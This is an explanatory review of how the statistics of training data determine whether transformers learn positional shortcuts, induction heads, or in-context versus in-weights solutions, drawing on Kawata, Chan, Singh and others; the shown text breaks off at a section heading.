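# How Pretraining Data Shapes the Algorithms and Circuits That Transformers Learn

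## What it means for training data to choose an algorithm

The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights. An optimiser adjusts these mostly during pretraining, changing them step by step until the network predicts a large body of text (or, in many laboratory studies, artificial sequences) well. The training objective measures only the predictions, and often several different procedures would give the same correct predictions on all the training data. The trained network uses one of these procedures, or a blend. Which one it uses depends to a surprising degree on the statistics of the data, such as how often items recur, how far apart they are, and how many distinct tasks the examples come from.

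### From tokens to predictions

Text enters a language model as tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary had about 50,000 entries in the small models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, took apart. At each point in a text the model gives every vocabulary entry a probability of coming next. Multiplying these along a sequence gives the probability of the whole:

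P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training raises the probability of the tokens that really did come next.

A transformer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents which token it is. Many models also encode the token's position in the sequence in that list. The small model in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) stores position and identity in separate blocks of the list, whereas ordinary models mix them together.

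Each layer then reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total, called the residual stream, is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Later layers can use what an early layer wrote unless a layer in between has subtracted it, so parts in different layers can contribute to the same computation.

A layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between positions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head at position i gives each position j, up to and including i itself, the score

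xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ / √d

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the running totals at the two positions, W_QK is a learned matrix and d is the size of the head. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head then adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV to the total at position i, where W_OV is a second learned matrix. So W_QK settles where the head looks and W_OV settles what it brings back. Since x carries both identity and position, the score can depend on either. One head may look for a particular word wherever it stands, while another looks one place back whatever stands there. Elhage and colleagues found heads of the second sort even in models with a single layer.

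The feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. They multiply the running total by a matrix whose columns act as pattern detectors, pass the results through a nonlinear function, and add a stored vector to the total for each pattern detected. After the last layer, another matrix converts the total into a score for every vocabulary entry, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

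A transformer with no layers can use only the current token to predict the next one. The best it can do is learn a table of which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Elhage and colleagues point out that this direct route from input to output remains in every larger transformer, alongside whatever the layers compute.

### The induction head, step by step

Suppose a model has to predict what follows the second A in the sequence A B … A, where the dots stand for other tokens. One way to get B is with a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. This circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers.

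1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer looks one place back from every position and writes down what it finds there. At B's position the running total now contains two facts: this token is B, and the token before it was A.
2. An induction head in a later layer works at the second A. It looks for a position whose "token before" entry matches the current token, finds B's position, and copies the identity of the token there. The probability of B goes up.

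The steps must happen in this order because B's position holds no information about A until the first step is done. A head that reads raw embeddings could find the earlier A but would have no direct way to find the token after it, so the standard circuit needs two layers. If there is no earlier A, the induction head in the model that Elhage and colleagues examined attends to the first token of the sequence and adds almost nothing. They also mention a second circuit for the same behaviour, available to models whose running total includes position, which locates the earlier A and then attends one place further along. So even a rule as simple as "copy what came next last time" can be implemented by more than one circuit.

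*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's score. A table of common word pairs wouldn't help with random tokens, so a head that passes this test is applying a rule that holds for any pair of tokens.

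### One training set, several rules

Suppose every training sequence has nine tokens, with A at positions 4 and 9, and B always follows A. The other six positions hold filler that varies between sequences. A model can predict the B after the final A by finding the earlier A and copying the token that followed it. It can also copy whatever is at position 5, which is a positional shortcut, a rule that picks a token by its place in the sequence. Or it can ignore the rest of the sequence and predict the token that most often follows A. All three rules are right on every sequence of this kind, so only a sequence built differently can distinguish them.

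| Rule | Training sequence: p q r A B s t u A | Test sequence: p A D q r s t u A |
|---|---|---|
| Copy what followed the earlier A | B | D |
| Copy the token at position 5 | B | r |
| Give the commonest successor of A | B | B |

The right-hand column is an out-of-distribution test. It uses inputs that never occur in training, chosen so that rival algorithms give different answers. Nothing in the training data makes D the correct answer. Researchers count it as correct because content-based copying is usually the rule they hope for, but the test would be just as informative without that judgement, since each answer indicates a different rule.

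A positional shortcut can work even when the answer's position varies. In Kawata and colleagues' data, sequences vary in length, but the filler before the first A is always as long as the filler between B and the second A. If each stretch of filler has ℓ tokens, the second A is at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer, B, is at (T + 1)/2. A model that uses only this formula reaches 100% training accuracy without comparing any tokens. Kawata and colleagues prove that the spread of ℓ in the data helps determine whether a small transformer ends up relying on the formula.

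Machine learning researchers usually test models on held-out examples, which are new examples from the same source as the training data. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it cannot distinguish between rules that agree on the whole source. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) gives an example from outside language. It describes two-layer transformers trained to report which points in a random 20-point network are connected by a path. The models were almost perfect on held-out random networks, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on networks made of two separate chains of ten points, or two fully linked groups of ten. Adding layers and searching widely over training settings did not help. One wrong pair of points fails the whole network, so most individual answers may still have been right, but a model that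 had learned a general method for tracing paths would have passed.

### Algorithmic bias

From here on, "algorithmic bias" means a trained model's tendency to use one algorithm rather than others that fit the training data equally well, which is how Kawata and colleagues use the phrase. In public debate, it usually means that an automated system treats some groups of people unfairly. The interpretability literature uses "bias" in that sense too. For example, Ferrando and colleagues list mitigating "biases" alongside fairness among the reasons to study language models. The two meanings are independent, because a preference for position 5 over content doesn't harm anyone by itself, and a model can treat people unfairly whichever copying rule it uses.

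The bias can also be partial. One head may copy by content while another copies by position, and the stronger signal determines the output. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a benchmark paper on this kind of copying, notes that where shortcuts exist, the induction circuit may fail to form, coexist with other mechanisms, or appear during training and later fade.

Saying that training data "choose" an algorithm is shorthand for saying that they determine which weight changes lower the prediction error most, and therefore which algorithm training strengthens. The optimiser makes those changes, and the architecture limits which algorithms are available.

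### Learning from the context and learning in the weights

Algorithms also differ in where they get their answers. In-context learning solves a task using information in the input, without changing the weights, while in-weights learning uses associations stored in the weights during training. In the table above, the most-common-successor rule is in-weights and the induction rule is in-context. The positional shortcut also takes its answer from the input, so an in-context algorithm is not necessarily general. In-context learning still depends on the weights, because training has to build the mechanism that reads the context.

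*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) used two tests to distinguish in-context learning from in-weights learning. In both, the model saw a series of labeled handwritten characters and then had to label a final one. The in-context test used new characters and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so the model could not rely on knowledge stored in its weights. In the in-weights test, the final character was a familiar one with its usual label, but no example of it appeared earlier in the sequence, so the context did not help.

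A separate group gave the distinction a formula. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, describe a simplified model as a mixture:

f(x) = α(x) · g(x) + (1 − α(x)) · h(x)

Here g uses only the final query and answers from memory, h blends the labels in the context, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ for every input x. One model can therefore answer from memory where training supplied plenty of examples and from context where it supplied few. Later training can also shift the balance. When the same researchers fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, to memorise certain data, its ability to learn from context declined.

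### Showing that a circuit does the work

Out-of-distribution tests show which rule a model's outputs follow, but not which parts of the model are responsible. Attention patterns are not enough to identify those parts either, because a head can attend to the expected token without affecting the model's output. To find the responsible parts, researchers alter the model's internal computation as it runs and check whether its output changes.

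The simplest way to interfere with a model is ablation, which means removing a part of it. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads across their collection of models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models built from attention alone, nearly all of that advantage came from induction heads. They did not ablate their largest models, and they describe the evidence there as mainly correlational.

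When researchers remove part of a model, they have to put something in its place, because later layers still need input. They can use zeros, the part's average output over many inputs, or its output on one other input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and random noise may push the model into a state that never arises in normal use, and damage in such a state is weak evidence of what the part normally does. Removal can also make a head seem less important than it is, because later parts sometimes compensate for the missing head and the output barely changes.

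Replacing a component's output with its output on another input is a form of activation patching. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model answers "Italy" to one input and "France" to another. Moving the output of one feed-forward layer from the second run into the first changes the answer from "Italy" to "France", so the layer must carry something that decides between the two countries.

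In the copying example, patching can provide evidence of algorithmic bias by testing which algorithm the model uses. We first run the model on X B … A and save the previous-token head's output at B's position, which encodes that the preceding token was X. We then run the model on A B … A, replacing only that head's output at B's position with the saved one. If the model relies on the induction circuit, the second head no longer matches the final A to B's position, so the probability of B should drop. If the model copies by position, the swap should make little difference.

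### Why weights alone are not enough

Elhage and colleagues argued that the algorithm of a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers can be read from its weights, without experiments. On their account, such a model is a table of which tokens tend to follow which, plus a collection of "skip-trigrams". These are patterns such as "keep … in mind", where an earlier token and the current token together raise the score of a third. They multiplied out the weight matrices and listed the largest entries.

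Skip-trigrams can't represent some rules that depend on a combination of earlier tokens. Consider sequences that begin with "up" or "down", continue with "left" or "right", and then have "=". The answer is 1 for up-left and down-right, and 0 for the other two. With skip-trigrams, each earlier token adds a fixed positive or negative amount to the score for 1. The amounts for "up" and "left" must sum to more than zero, and so must those for "down" and "right", so the total of all four must be positive. The other two sequences require the same total to be negative, so no set of amounts gives the right answer for all four sequences.

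Two attention heads in one layer can solve the task. The first attends almost entirely to "down" whenever "down" is present, and writes nothing. When "down" is absent, it attends to the second token and writes 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". The second head does the same with "up", but writes 0 for "left" and 1 for "right" when "up" is absent. This works because attention weights sum to one, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this effect in a technical note but do not pursue it. Someone who read only the tables would see that "left" favours 1 in one head and 0 in the other, and might conclude that the heads cancel out.

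Which entries take effect depends on which tokens occur together in the data. If "down" never occurred, the same weights would amount to the rule "left means 1". An account of a circuit therefore has to include the inputs it runs on. Too narrow a set of inputs is misleading, though, because a head that seems to do only arithmetic when researchers test it on nothing but sums may mostly do something else on ordinary text. To learn how data shape a circuit, researchers need the training distribution to explain why the circuit formed, and inputs from outside that distribution to find out what it computes.

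## Copying after a trigger token: by position or by content

Kawata and colleagues summarise the spread of filler lengths in their training data as a single number. In their copying task, this number largely determines whether a very small transformer copies by position or by content.

### Where the task comes from

The task simplifies one that Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) used in *Birth of a Transformer* to watch an induction head form. They generated 256-character sequences from a table of which character tends to follow which in Shakespeare, but overrode the table for a few trigger characters. For each sequence, they picked a new output character for each trigger and placed it after every occurrence of that trigger. A model can predict ordinary characters from the table, but it can only predict a trigger's output by looking at what followed that trigger earlier in the same sequence.

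A two-layer transformer predicted these outputs with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same characters throughout training, and with 95% accuracy when they changed from sequence to sequence. A one-layer transformer reached only about 55%. With fixed triggers, the induction head responded only to those characters, whereas with changing triggers it responded to any repeated character. Models trained on outputs drawn evenly from the alphabet predicted both usual and unusual outputs well at test time, while models trained only on outputs that plausibly follow the trigger in Shakespeare did worse on unusual ones.

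In those sequences a trigger can appear anywhere, so its position gives no reliable clue to the output. Kawata and colleagues added such a clue. Their vocabulary has N tokens, and N_trg of them serve only as triggers. To make a training sequence, they draw a trigger t, an output o from the other tokens, and a gap length ℓ, which has probability q(ℓ). The sequence is then

ℓ filler tokens, t, o, ℓ filler tokens, t

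and the model has to predict o. The filler never includes a trigger. The equal gaps are what make the positional formula work: the answer is always at ℓ + 2 = (T + 1)/2, where T is the position of the second trigger. At test time the two gaps may differ. Kawata and colleagues say that a model generalises only if it gives the right output for every pair of gaps that fits within the maximum length.

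### What two gradient steps store

The model in the proof has one layer with one attention head. Each token's embedding has separate blocks for its position, its identity, and the token before it. The last block replaces the previous-token head of the standard induction circuit, so a single layer is enough to copy by content. All the weights start at zero. Training takes one gradient step on the value matrix W_V, which maps the attended embeddings to vocabulary scores, and then one on W_KQ, which determines which tokens the head attends to.

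Before the first step, the head attends equally to all T positions and gives every token the same probability. The answer o always appears in the context at position ℓ + 2, and again at position ℓ + 3 as the "token before". Any other ordinary token appears only by chance. The gradient on W_V therefore links each ordinary token in the context to a prediction of that same token. After this step, the model slightly favours tokens that are in the context, but it still attends equally to all positions.

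The second step changes where it looks. More attention to positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3 would now raise the score of the right answer. So the gradient on W_KQ links the features of the place the head is looking from to the features of the places it should look at. The head is looking from position T, where the token is t. The answer is at position ℓ + 2, where the token before is t. Suppose there is one trigger type and the gap never varies. Leaving out the terms that link a position to a token or a token to a position, Kawata and colleagues get

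W_KQ ∝ (1/T) · [p(ℓ+2) + p(ℓ+3)] p(T)ᵀ + (1/T) · e′(t) e(t)ᵀ

Here p(i) is the vector for position i, e(t) is the vector for token t in the identity block, and e′(t) is the vector for t in the "token before" block. The first term is the positional shortcut, in which position T attends to positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3. The second term is the induction rule, in which token t attends to any token that comes right after a t.

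Both terms come from the same gradient step, so the trained model always contains both algorithms. Its behaviour depends on which term is stronger. The factor 1/T appears because the head initially gave each position 1/T of its attention, so a long sequence changes the weights less than a short one.

### The max-sum ratio

When the gap varies, W_KQ is an average over all the gap lengths. Each gap length ℓ has its own T and answer position, so it adds to a separate positional entry with strength q(ℓ)/T(ℓ). The model stores the shortcut as a lookup table (position 9 attends to position 5, position 11 to position 6, and so on) rather than representing the formula (T + 1)/2. The induction entry for a trigger is the same for every gap length, so the contributions to it add up to Σ q(ℓ)/T(ℓ).

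T grows roughly in proportion to ℓ, and Kawata and colleagues show that replacing T with ℓ changes the comparison only by a constant factor. The strength of the largest positional entry relative to the induction entry is then the max-sum ratio:

R = max q(ℓ)/ℓ ÷ Σ q(ℓ)/ℓ

If the gap is always 3, the sum has one term and R = 1. If the gap is equally likely to be any length from 3 to 8, the equal probabilities cancel, and

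R = (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 0.333 ÷ 1.218 ≈ 0.27

The number of trigger types, N_trg, also matters. Each trigger appears in only 1/N_trg of the sequences, and only those sequences strengthen its induction entry. A positional entry is strengthened by every sequence with the same gap, whichever trigger it contains. The strength of the positional shortcut relative to the induction rule is therefore about N_trg × R, and the induction rule dominates when R is below a threshold of order 1/N_trg.

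A small example shows the switch. Suppose there are two trigger types, and a nine-token test sequence has its triggers at positions 2 and 9. The right answer is at position 3, but the shortcut points to position 5. If training used only gaps of 3, position 5 scores 1/9 ≈ 0.111 and position 3 scores half that, 0.056, so the model copies the wrong token. If training used gaps from 3 to 8, position 5 scores only 1/6 × 1/9 ≈ 0.019. Position 3 scores half the average of 1/T over the six gaps, about 0.038, so the model copies the right token. These scores omit the common learning-rate factor, as well as the terms left out of the formula for W_KQ above.

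Bietti and colleagues had already found that in-context learning was slower when triggers varied across the dataset than when they were fixed. They attributed this to the larger number of associations that the attention matrix had to store. Learning was also slower when each sequence contained fewer triggers, probably because there were then fewer outputs to learn from.

### What the theorem guarantees

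Kawata and colleagues prove that there are two thresholds, ε₁ and ε₂, both proportional to 1/N_trg. The trained model is right on every permitted test sequence if R is below ε₁, and fails on at least one if R is above ε₂. The failure result is much weaker, because it requires only one bad sequence. The sequence in the proof uses the same filler token u everywhere and moves the first trigger away from its usual place. The model still reads from the usual place, which now contains u, so it predicts u.

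The theorem requires a large learning rate, which scales up all the attention scores. Softmax then gives nearly all the attention to the positions with the highest scores, even if those scores were only modestly higher before scaling. The theory therefore has a switch between the rules, although the weights contain a mixture of them.

The main version of the theorem assumes infinite training data, so a model trained on fixed gaps keeps the shortcut no matter how many such sequences it trains on. A second version covers finite data. When K gap lengths are equally likely, the number of sequences that the proof requires for the W_KQ step grows in proportion to K. The number required for the W_V step also grows with K, and with the length of the gaps.

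The proof also assumes that every gap is at least 4 and that the sequence length is much smaller than the vocabulary size. The theorem therefore does not cover the examples with a gap of 3, though they still illustrate the mechanism.

### Longer gaps and the cheapest training set

R divides each probability by ℓ, so it depends on the lengths of the gaps as well as the number of different lengths. Six equally likely gaps from 13 to 18 give R ≈ 0.20, compared with 0.27 for six gaps from 3 to 8. The longer gaps differ less in relative terms, so no single length dominates the sum.

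This matters most when there are many trigger types. Suppose there are ten, and the threshold is exactly 1/10. If the gaps are equally likely and start from 1, they must run to 12,367 before R falls to the threshold, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows extremely slowly. If they start from 10, they only need to run to 26. In general, Kawata and colleagues show that a range starting at 1 has to be exponentially wide in N_trg, while a range starting near N_trg only has to be about N_trg wide.

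However, the computation in an attention layer grows with the square of the sequence length, so Kawata and colleagues looked for the distribution with the smallest average ℓ² that still satisfies R ≤ 1/N_trg. Their solution uses only the gaps from 1 to N_trg, each with probability proportional to its length.

With three trigger types, a solution gives the gaps 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Each probability divided by its gap is 1/6, so R = 1/3. A distribution over k different gaps can't have an R below 1/k, so reaching 1/3 requires at least three gaps. With exactly three, R reaches 1/3 only if the three values of q(ℓ)/ℓ are equal, and the three shortest gaps are the best choice. Kawata and colleagues prove that adding longer gaps doesn't help.

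| Distribution of gaps | R | Average ℓ² |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 to 3, equally likely | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| 1, 2, 3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 1 to 11, equally likely | 0.33 | 46 |
| 3 to 8, equally likely | 0.27 | 33 |
| 13 to 18, equally likely | 0.20 | 243 |

The optimum should not be used directly to design training data, because the theorem says that the threshold is proportional to 1/N_trg, while the optimisation treats it as equal to 1/N_trg. With a single trigger type, the constraint becomes R ≤ 1, which every distribution satisfies, so the optimisation would choose a fixed gap of 1, where the shortcut is strongest. The calculation also ignores how many sequences training needs, and Kawata and colleagues note that including this could change the optimum. The finding most likely to carry over is that longer gaps should be more common than shorter ones,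 to offset their weaker effect on the weights.

### Testing the one-layer model

Kawata and colleagues first checked their account on the model from the proof, using the trained W_KQ for a vocabulary of 16 tokens with two triggers. After training on gaps of 3 only, the matrix had a strong entry linking position 9 to position 5 and weaker entries for the induction rule. After training on gaps from 3 to 8, the positional entries were each weaker and spread over many pairs of positions, while the induction entries were as strong as before.

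They then trained models on many ranges of gaps, with the shortest gap ℓ_min and the longest gap ℓ_max each between 3 and 15. They trained each model with one gradient step on each matrix, using 8,192 training sequences, and tested it on 1,024 sequences. To make a test sequence, they took a total length from training and moved the first trigger so that the two gaps were no longer equal. Reusing lengths from training makes the test demanding, because the model has stored a positional entry for those lengths.

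For a given shortest gap, accuracy on these sequences tended to rise as the longest gap increased. With more trigger types, the models needed a wider range of gaps to reach the same accuracy. Both trends agree with the theory.

The wrong answers are more informative than the accuracy, because the theory predicts which wrong tokens the model should choose. Kawata and colleagues looked for two kinds of error:

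- In a pseudo-trigger error, the model copies the token at (T + 1)/2, where the answer would have been if the gaps were equal.
- In a leftmost error, the model copies the token at position ℓ_min + 2, where the answer stood in the shortest training sequences, wherever the second trigger is.

The leftmost error comes from one of the links that the simplified formula for W_KQ omits, a learned association between the trigger token and the positions where answers have appeared. The shortest sequences contribute most to this link. Like the induction entry, it is split between the trigger types, which fits Kawata and colleagues' expectation that leftmost errors are most likely when there are few trigger types.

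Both errors occurred, and both became rarer as the longest gap increased. Pseudo-trigger errors were most common when the shortest and longest gaps were similar in length, which is when R is high. The counts slightly overstate the errors because Kawata and colleagues did not remove cases where the token at the predicted position was the right answer by chance.

### A three-layer model with ordinary training

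The second experiment drops most of the simplifications. Kawata and colleagues used a transformer with three layers, one attention head per layer, feed-forward layers and separate key and query matrices. They trained all the weights together with AdamW, an optimiser widely used for language models. They also removed the "token before" block from the embedding, so the model had to learn which token came before which. The vocabulary had 32 tokens and one trigger. The shortest gap ranged from 4 to 20 and the longest from 4 to 40, both in steps of 4.

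Again, a wider range of gaps gave higher accuracy on the test sequences and fewer errors of both kinds. The change was more gradual than in the one-layer model, with no clear line between the ranges that worked and those that didn't.

This is good evidence that varied gaps favour copying by content outside the proof's setting, but it doesn't confirm the formula for R. The results are organised by shortest and longest gap, and many formulas would predict improvement in the same direction. With only one trigger type, the experiment can't test the 1/N_trg threshold either. R also may not carry over exactly. It compares raw gradient sizes, but AdamW rescales the update to each weight according to the size of its recent gradients, which should reduce the advantage of entries with large gradients.

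Training stopped once a model passed 90% accuracy on new sequences like those it was trained on, so the results describe models that had only just learned the task. Longer training might have changed how much they relied on each rule. The evidence also comes entirely from the models' outputs. A model that avoids both positional errors is probably copying by content, but only interventions on its attention heads could show whether it uses the standard two-step induction circuit.

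### Which simplifications matter

The proof covers only one gradient step per matrix. Real training takes thousands, and each step changes the attention pattern that the next one starts from. One rule's early lead over the other could last, because a model that already predicts the training data well with the shortcut has little error left to drive further learning. The lead could also disappear if later steps strengthen the two rules at different rates. The three-layer experiment suggests that variety still helps after many steps, but it doesn't show how the balance between the rules changed during training.

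Supplying the previous token in the embedding is a bigger simplification, because it removes the need for a previous-token head, the part of the circuit that Bietti and colleagues found slowest to form. They froze different parts of a simplified two-layer model and measured what the rest could learn. The second layer's output matrix had to be learned first, since the attention matrices learned nothing without it. The second layer's attention was then easier to learn than the first layer's. They also proved that, in an idealised case, three gradient steps in this order are enough to build an induction head, with the previous-token head learned last.

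In Bietti and colleagues' model, the previous-token head also depended on position. It stored a separate link from each position to the one before it and learned the links for early positions much faster than those for late ones. The researchers think this is because the head mostly needs to find each trigger's first appearance, which tends to come early.

The max-sum ratio R may overstate the advantage of induction. In Kawata and colleagues' model, varied gaps weaken the shortcut and leave the induction rule at full strength. But if the model had to learn its own previous-token head as separate links for each position, varied gaps would spread that learning over many positions too, weakening both rules. The three-layer model had to learn this step and still did better with more variety, so variety presumably weakens the shortcut more than the induction rule. How much more is unknown, and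 Kawata and colleagues leave the analysis of a two-layer model to future work.

They also leave open what happens with other ways of encoding position. Their model gives every position its own label, so the lookup table needs a separate entry for each sequence length. Many current language models instead encode the distance between two tokens. In Kawata and colleagues' data, the answer is ℓ + 1 places before the second trigger, so a rule based on distance would also have to change with ℓ, and varied gaps should still weaken it.

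If the filler between the triggers always had the same length but the filler before the first trigger varied, the effect of that variety would depend on how the model represents position. A model with a label for each position would need a different entry for every sequence length, so variety would weaken the shortcut as before. A model that encodes distance would need only one rule, "look back this many places", and every sequence would strengthen it. R as defined therefore applies only to the first kind of model.

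### When more data changes the outcome

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar switch between position and content, but in their model the cause was the amount of training data. They studied a single attention layer that learns to imitate a target. The target mixes the tokens of a sentence using the weights

(1 − ω) × (attention based on content) + ω × (a fixed pattern based on position)

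where ω is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the task depends on position. In the case they worked out in detail, each sentence has two tokens, and each token is a list of d random numbers. They let d and the number of training sentences n grow together, so that only their ratio α = n/d matters.

They found that the layer can converge to either a positional solution, in which its weights line up with the position codes but not with the content rule in the target, or a content-based solution, in which the reverse holds. The positional solution has the lower training loss when α is below a critical value, and the content-based solution has the lower loss above it. The critical value generally rises with ω, because the content rule is harder to detect when it makes up less of the target.

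The content-based solution also matters for accuracy. Cui and colleagues compared the attention layer with a simpler linear layer that can only use position. In the setting they examined most closely, the attention layer did worse than the linear layer as long as its best solution was positional. In every setting they tried, the attention layer overtook the linear layer only once there was enough data for the content-based solution to be better than the positional one.

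These results show which solution is best, but training may not find it. In the main simulations, Cui and colleagues started the layer close to the solution they wanted to reach. For the content-based solution, they started from the target's own weights, which a real learner would not know. From random starting points, training sometimes reached one solution, sometimes the other, and sometimes got stuck elsewhere. The derivation also assumes without proof that an auxiliary algorithm converges, although the simulations agreed well with the predictions.

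The two switches have different causes. In Cui and colleagues' model, the two solutions usually fit the training data to different degrees, and adding data changes which one fits better, so this isn't algorithmic bias in the sense of a preference among equally good fits. In Kawata and colleagues' task, both rules fit the training data perfectly, and the sizes of the first gradients determine which one the model learns. Ten times as many sequences with a gap of 3 would leave R at 1, whereas the same number with gaps from 3 to 8 would lower it to 0.27.

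## Labelled image sequences: learning from context or from memory

Both copying rules in Kawata and colleagues' task take the answer from the input, but a model may also have the answer stored in its weights. In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues built a task that a transformer can solve either way, and varied the training data to see which method it learned. Later researchers trained models on the task for longer, examined their circuits, and revised some of the original conclusions.

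### Bursty and non-bursty sequences

The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 different people. Each character is a class, and its label is a number that stays the same throughout training. A sequence has eight labelled drawings followed by an unlabelled one, the query, whose label the model has to predict.

In a bursty sequence, three of the eight drawings show the same character as the query. Three more show a second character, so giving the most common label isn't enough. The name comes from a property of language, where a word that is rare overall tends to recur within a single text. In a non-bursty sequence, every drawing is a random pick. In these examples, letters stand for characters and numbers for labels:

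| Sequence | Labelled drawings | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty training | K 41, R 7, K 41, F 903, R 7, K 41, R 7, D 256 | K | 41 |
| Non-bursty training | F 903, T 118, A 530, M 64, D 256, P 1207, W 77, J 340 | K | 41 |
| In-context test | X 1, Y 0, Y 0, X 1, X 1, Y 0, X 1, Y 0 | X | 1 |
| In-weights test | W 77, A 530, J 340, F 903, M 64, T 118, P 1207, D 256 | K | 41 |

A model can solve the bursty sequence by finding the other Ks and copying their label, or by remembering that K is 41. The non-bursty sequence requires memory, because eight random drawings from about 1,600 classes include the query's character only about once in 200 sequences. The last two rows show the tests described earlier, one solvable only from context and the other only from memory. In the in-context test, the researchers compare only the model's scores for 0 and 1, so chance is 50%, compared with about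 1 in 1,600 in the in-weights test.

### What each property of the data did

A higher share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. This is partly due to the experiment's design, because a model that uses only the context fails on non-bursty sequences. The other experiments kept the bursty share at 90% and changed something else, so they are better evidence of which kind of learning a model tends to develop.

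Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and reduced memorisation. Rotating and flipping the drawings to make 12,800 classes pushed both trends further. The lower frequency of each class doesn't fully explain the drop in memorisation, because the model with 1,600 classes was much slower to memorise even when Chan and colleagues compared models trained on each class equally often.

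Greater variation within a class strengthened in-context learning, which was less expected. In the easiest condition, every appearance of a character used the same drawing. In harder conditions, the researchers added random noise to that drawing or used all 20 drawings of the character. This variation made it harder to match the query to the context, but it hampered memorisation even more. In-context learning also grew stronger when each class had several possible labels and kept one of them throughout a sequence, much as an ambiguous word usually keeps one meaning within a text.

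None of these models did well on both tests. Chan and colleagues trained models with both abilities by making some classes much more common than others. They used a Zipfian distribution, in which the class of rank x has a probability proportional to 1/x^α, where α sets the skew. At α = 0, all classes are equally likely. At α = 1, with 12,800 classes, the ten most common account for about 29% of the draws. Models trained at α = 1 memorised these ten and still learned from context. More skew weakened in-context learning, and no amount of skew led models to memorise the rare classes. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipfian distribution, with α close to 1.

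Architecture also mattered. Two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a running summary forward, never learned from context on the same data. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) reports that strong gating at the start of training only delayed in-context learning in a simplified version of Mamba, a newer architecture that also carries a summary forward. Memorisation dominated for a while before in-context learning recovered, whereas with weak initial gating the model quickly learned to answer from context. However, memorisation could solve only part of that task, so the model could still improve by learning from context.

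### Why the induction head forms suddenly

In-context learning in these tasks often appears abruptly after a long plateau. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, studied this change in a small attention-only network that showed the same dependence on the data. Reddy modelled the induction head's attention scores with three parameters and traced the jump to a set of nested steps. Each step is of little use until the others are partly in place, so training is slow at first and then speeds up.

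This is because progress on any part of a circuit increases the pressure to strengthen the others. Suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths a, b and c, and its error is (1 − abc)². The pressure to strengthen a is then 2bc(1 − abc). This is about 0.02 when all three strengths are 0.1, and about 0.44, or 22 times as much, when they are 0.5.

Singh and colleagues (2024), in *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, tested this kind of explanation by holding parts of a network's activity fixed during training. They identified three interacting subcircuits whose joint development produced the jump. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads take longer to form when contexts are longer, which is consistent with Kawata and colleagues' formula, in which the gradient on the attention weights shrinks as 1/T.

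### In-context learning that fades

Stephanie Chan and colleagues stopped training after about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued for up to 50 million. They trained only on bursty sequences, so every training example could be solved either from context or from memory. In-context learning emerged, peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling and accuracy on the in-weights test slowly rose. The bias had shifted from context to memory even though the training data had not changed. Models trained on Markov chains can also generalise only temporarily.

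Making the network deeper didn't stop in-context learning from declining. In-context learning peaked higher with either more drawings per character or more characters, but the later decline was steeper with more drawings and gentler with more characters. To compare the two, Singh and colleagues trained on 256,000 images divided into either 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each or 1,600 characters with 160 each. In-context learning was stronger and lasted longer with 12,800 characters. A Zipfian skew of α = 1 delayed the peak and slowed the decline, but at α = 2 in-context learning never appeared.

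The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With a moderate penalty, in-context learning did not decline for as long as the researchers trained, and in-weights learning faded instead. They concluded that the in-context solution needs smaller weights than the in-weights one. Penalising only the feed-forward layers or only the image encoder also helped, but penalising only the attention layers did not. Earlier work had located stored associations in feed-forward layers, so this result suggests that in-context learning fades because in-weights learning displaces it.

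Singh and colleagues suspected that the two methods compete for space in the residual stream. Wider networks, which have more space, did keep in-context learning for longer. When the data allowed only one method, extra width consistently helped memory but not in-context learning, so the longer retention probably came from reduced competition.

Singh and colleagues conjectured that softmax is part of the reason models come to answer from memory, even though answering from context can also reach perfect accuracy. Softmax always leaves some attention on the wrong drawings, so an answer from context is never quite certain, and the training objective keeps rewarding greater certainty. When they replaced the images with token embeddings from Meta's LLaMA models, in-context learning faded even sooner, but they did not train language models on text.

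### When memory catches up

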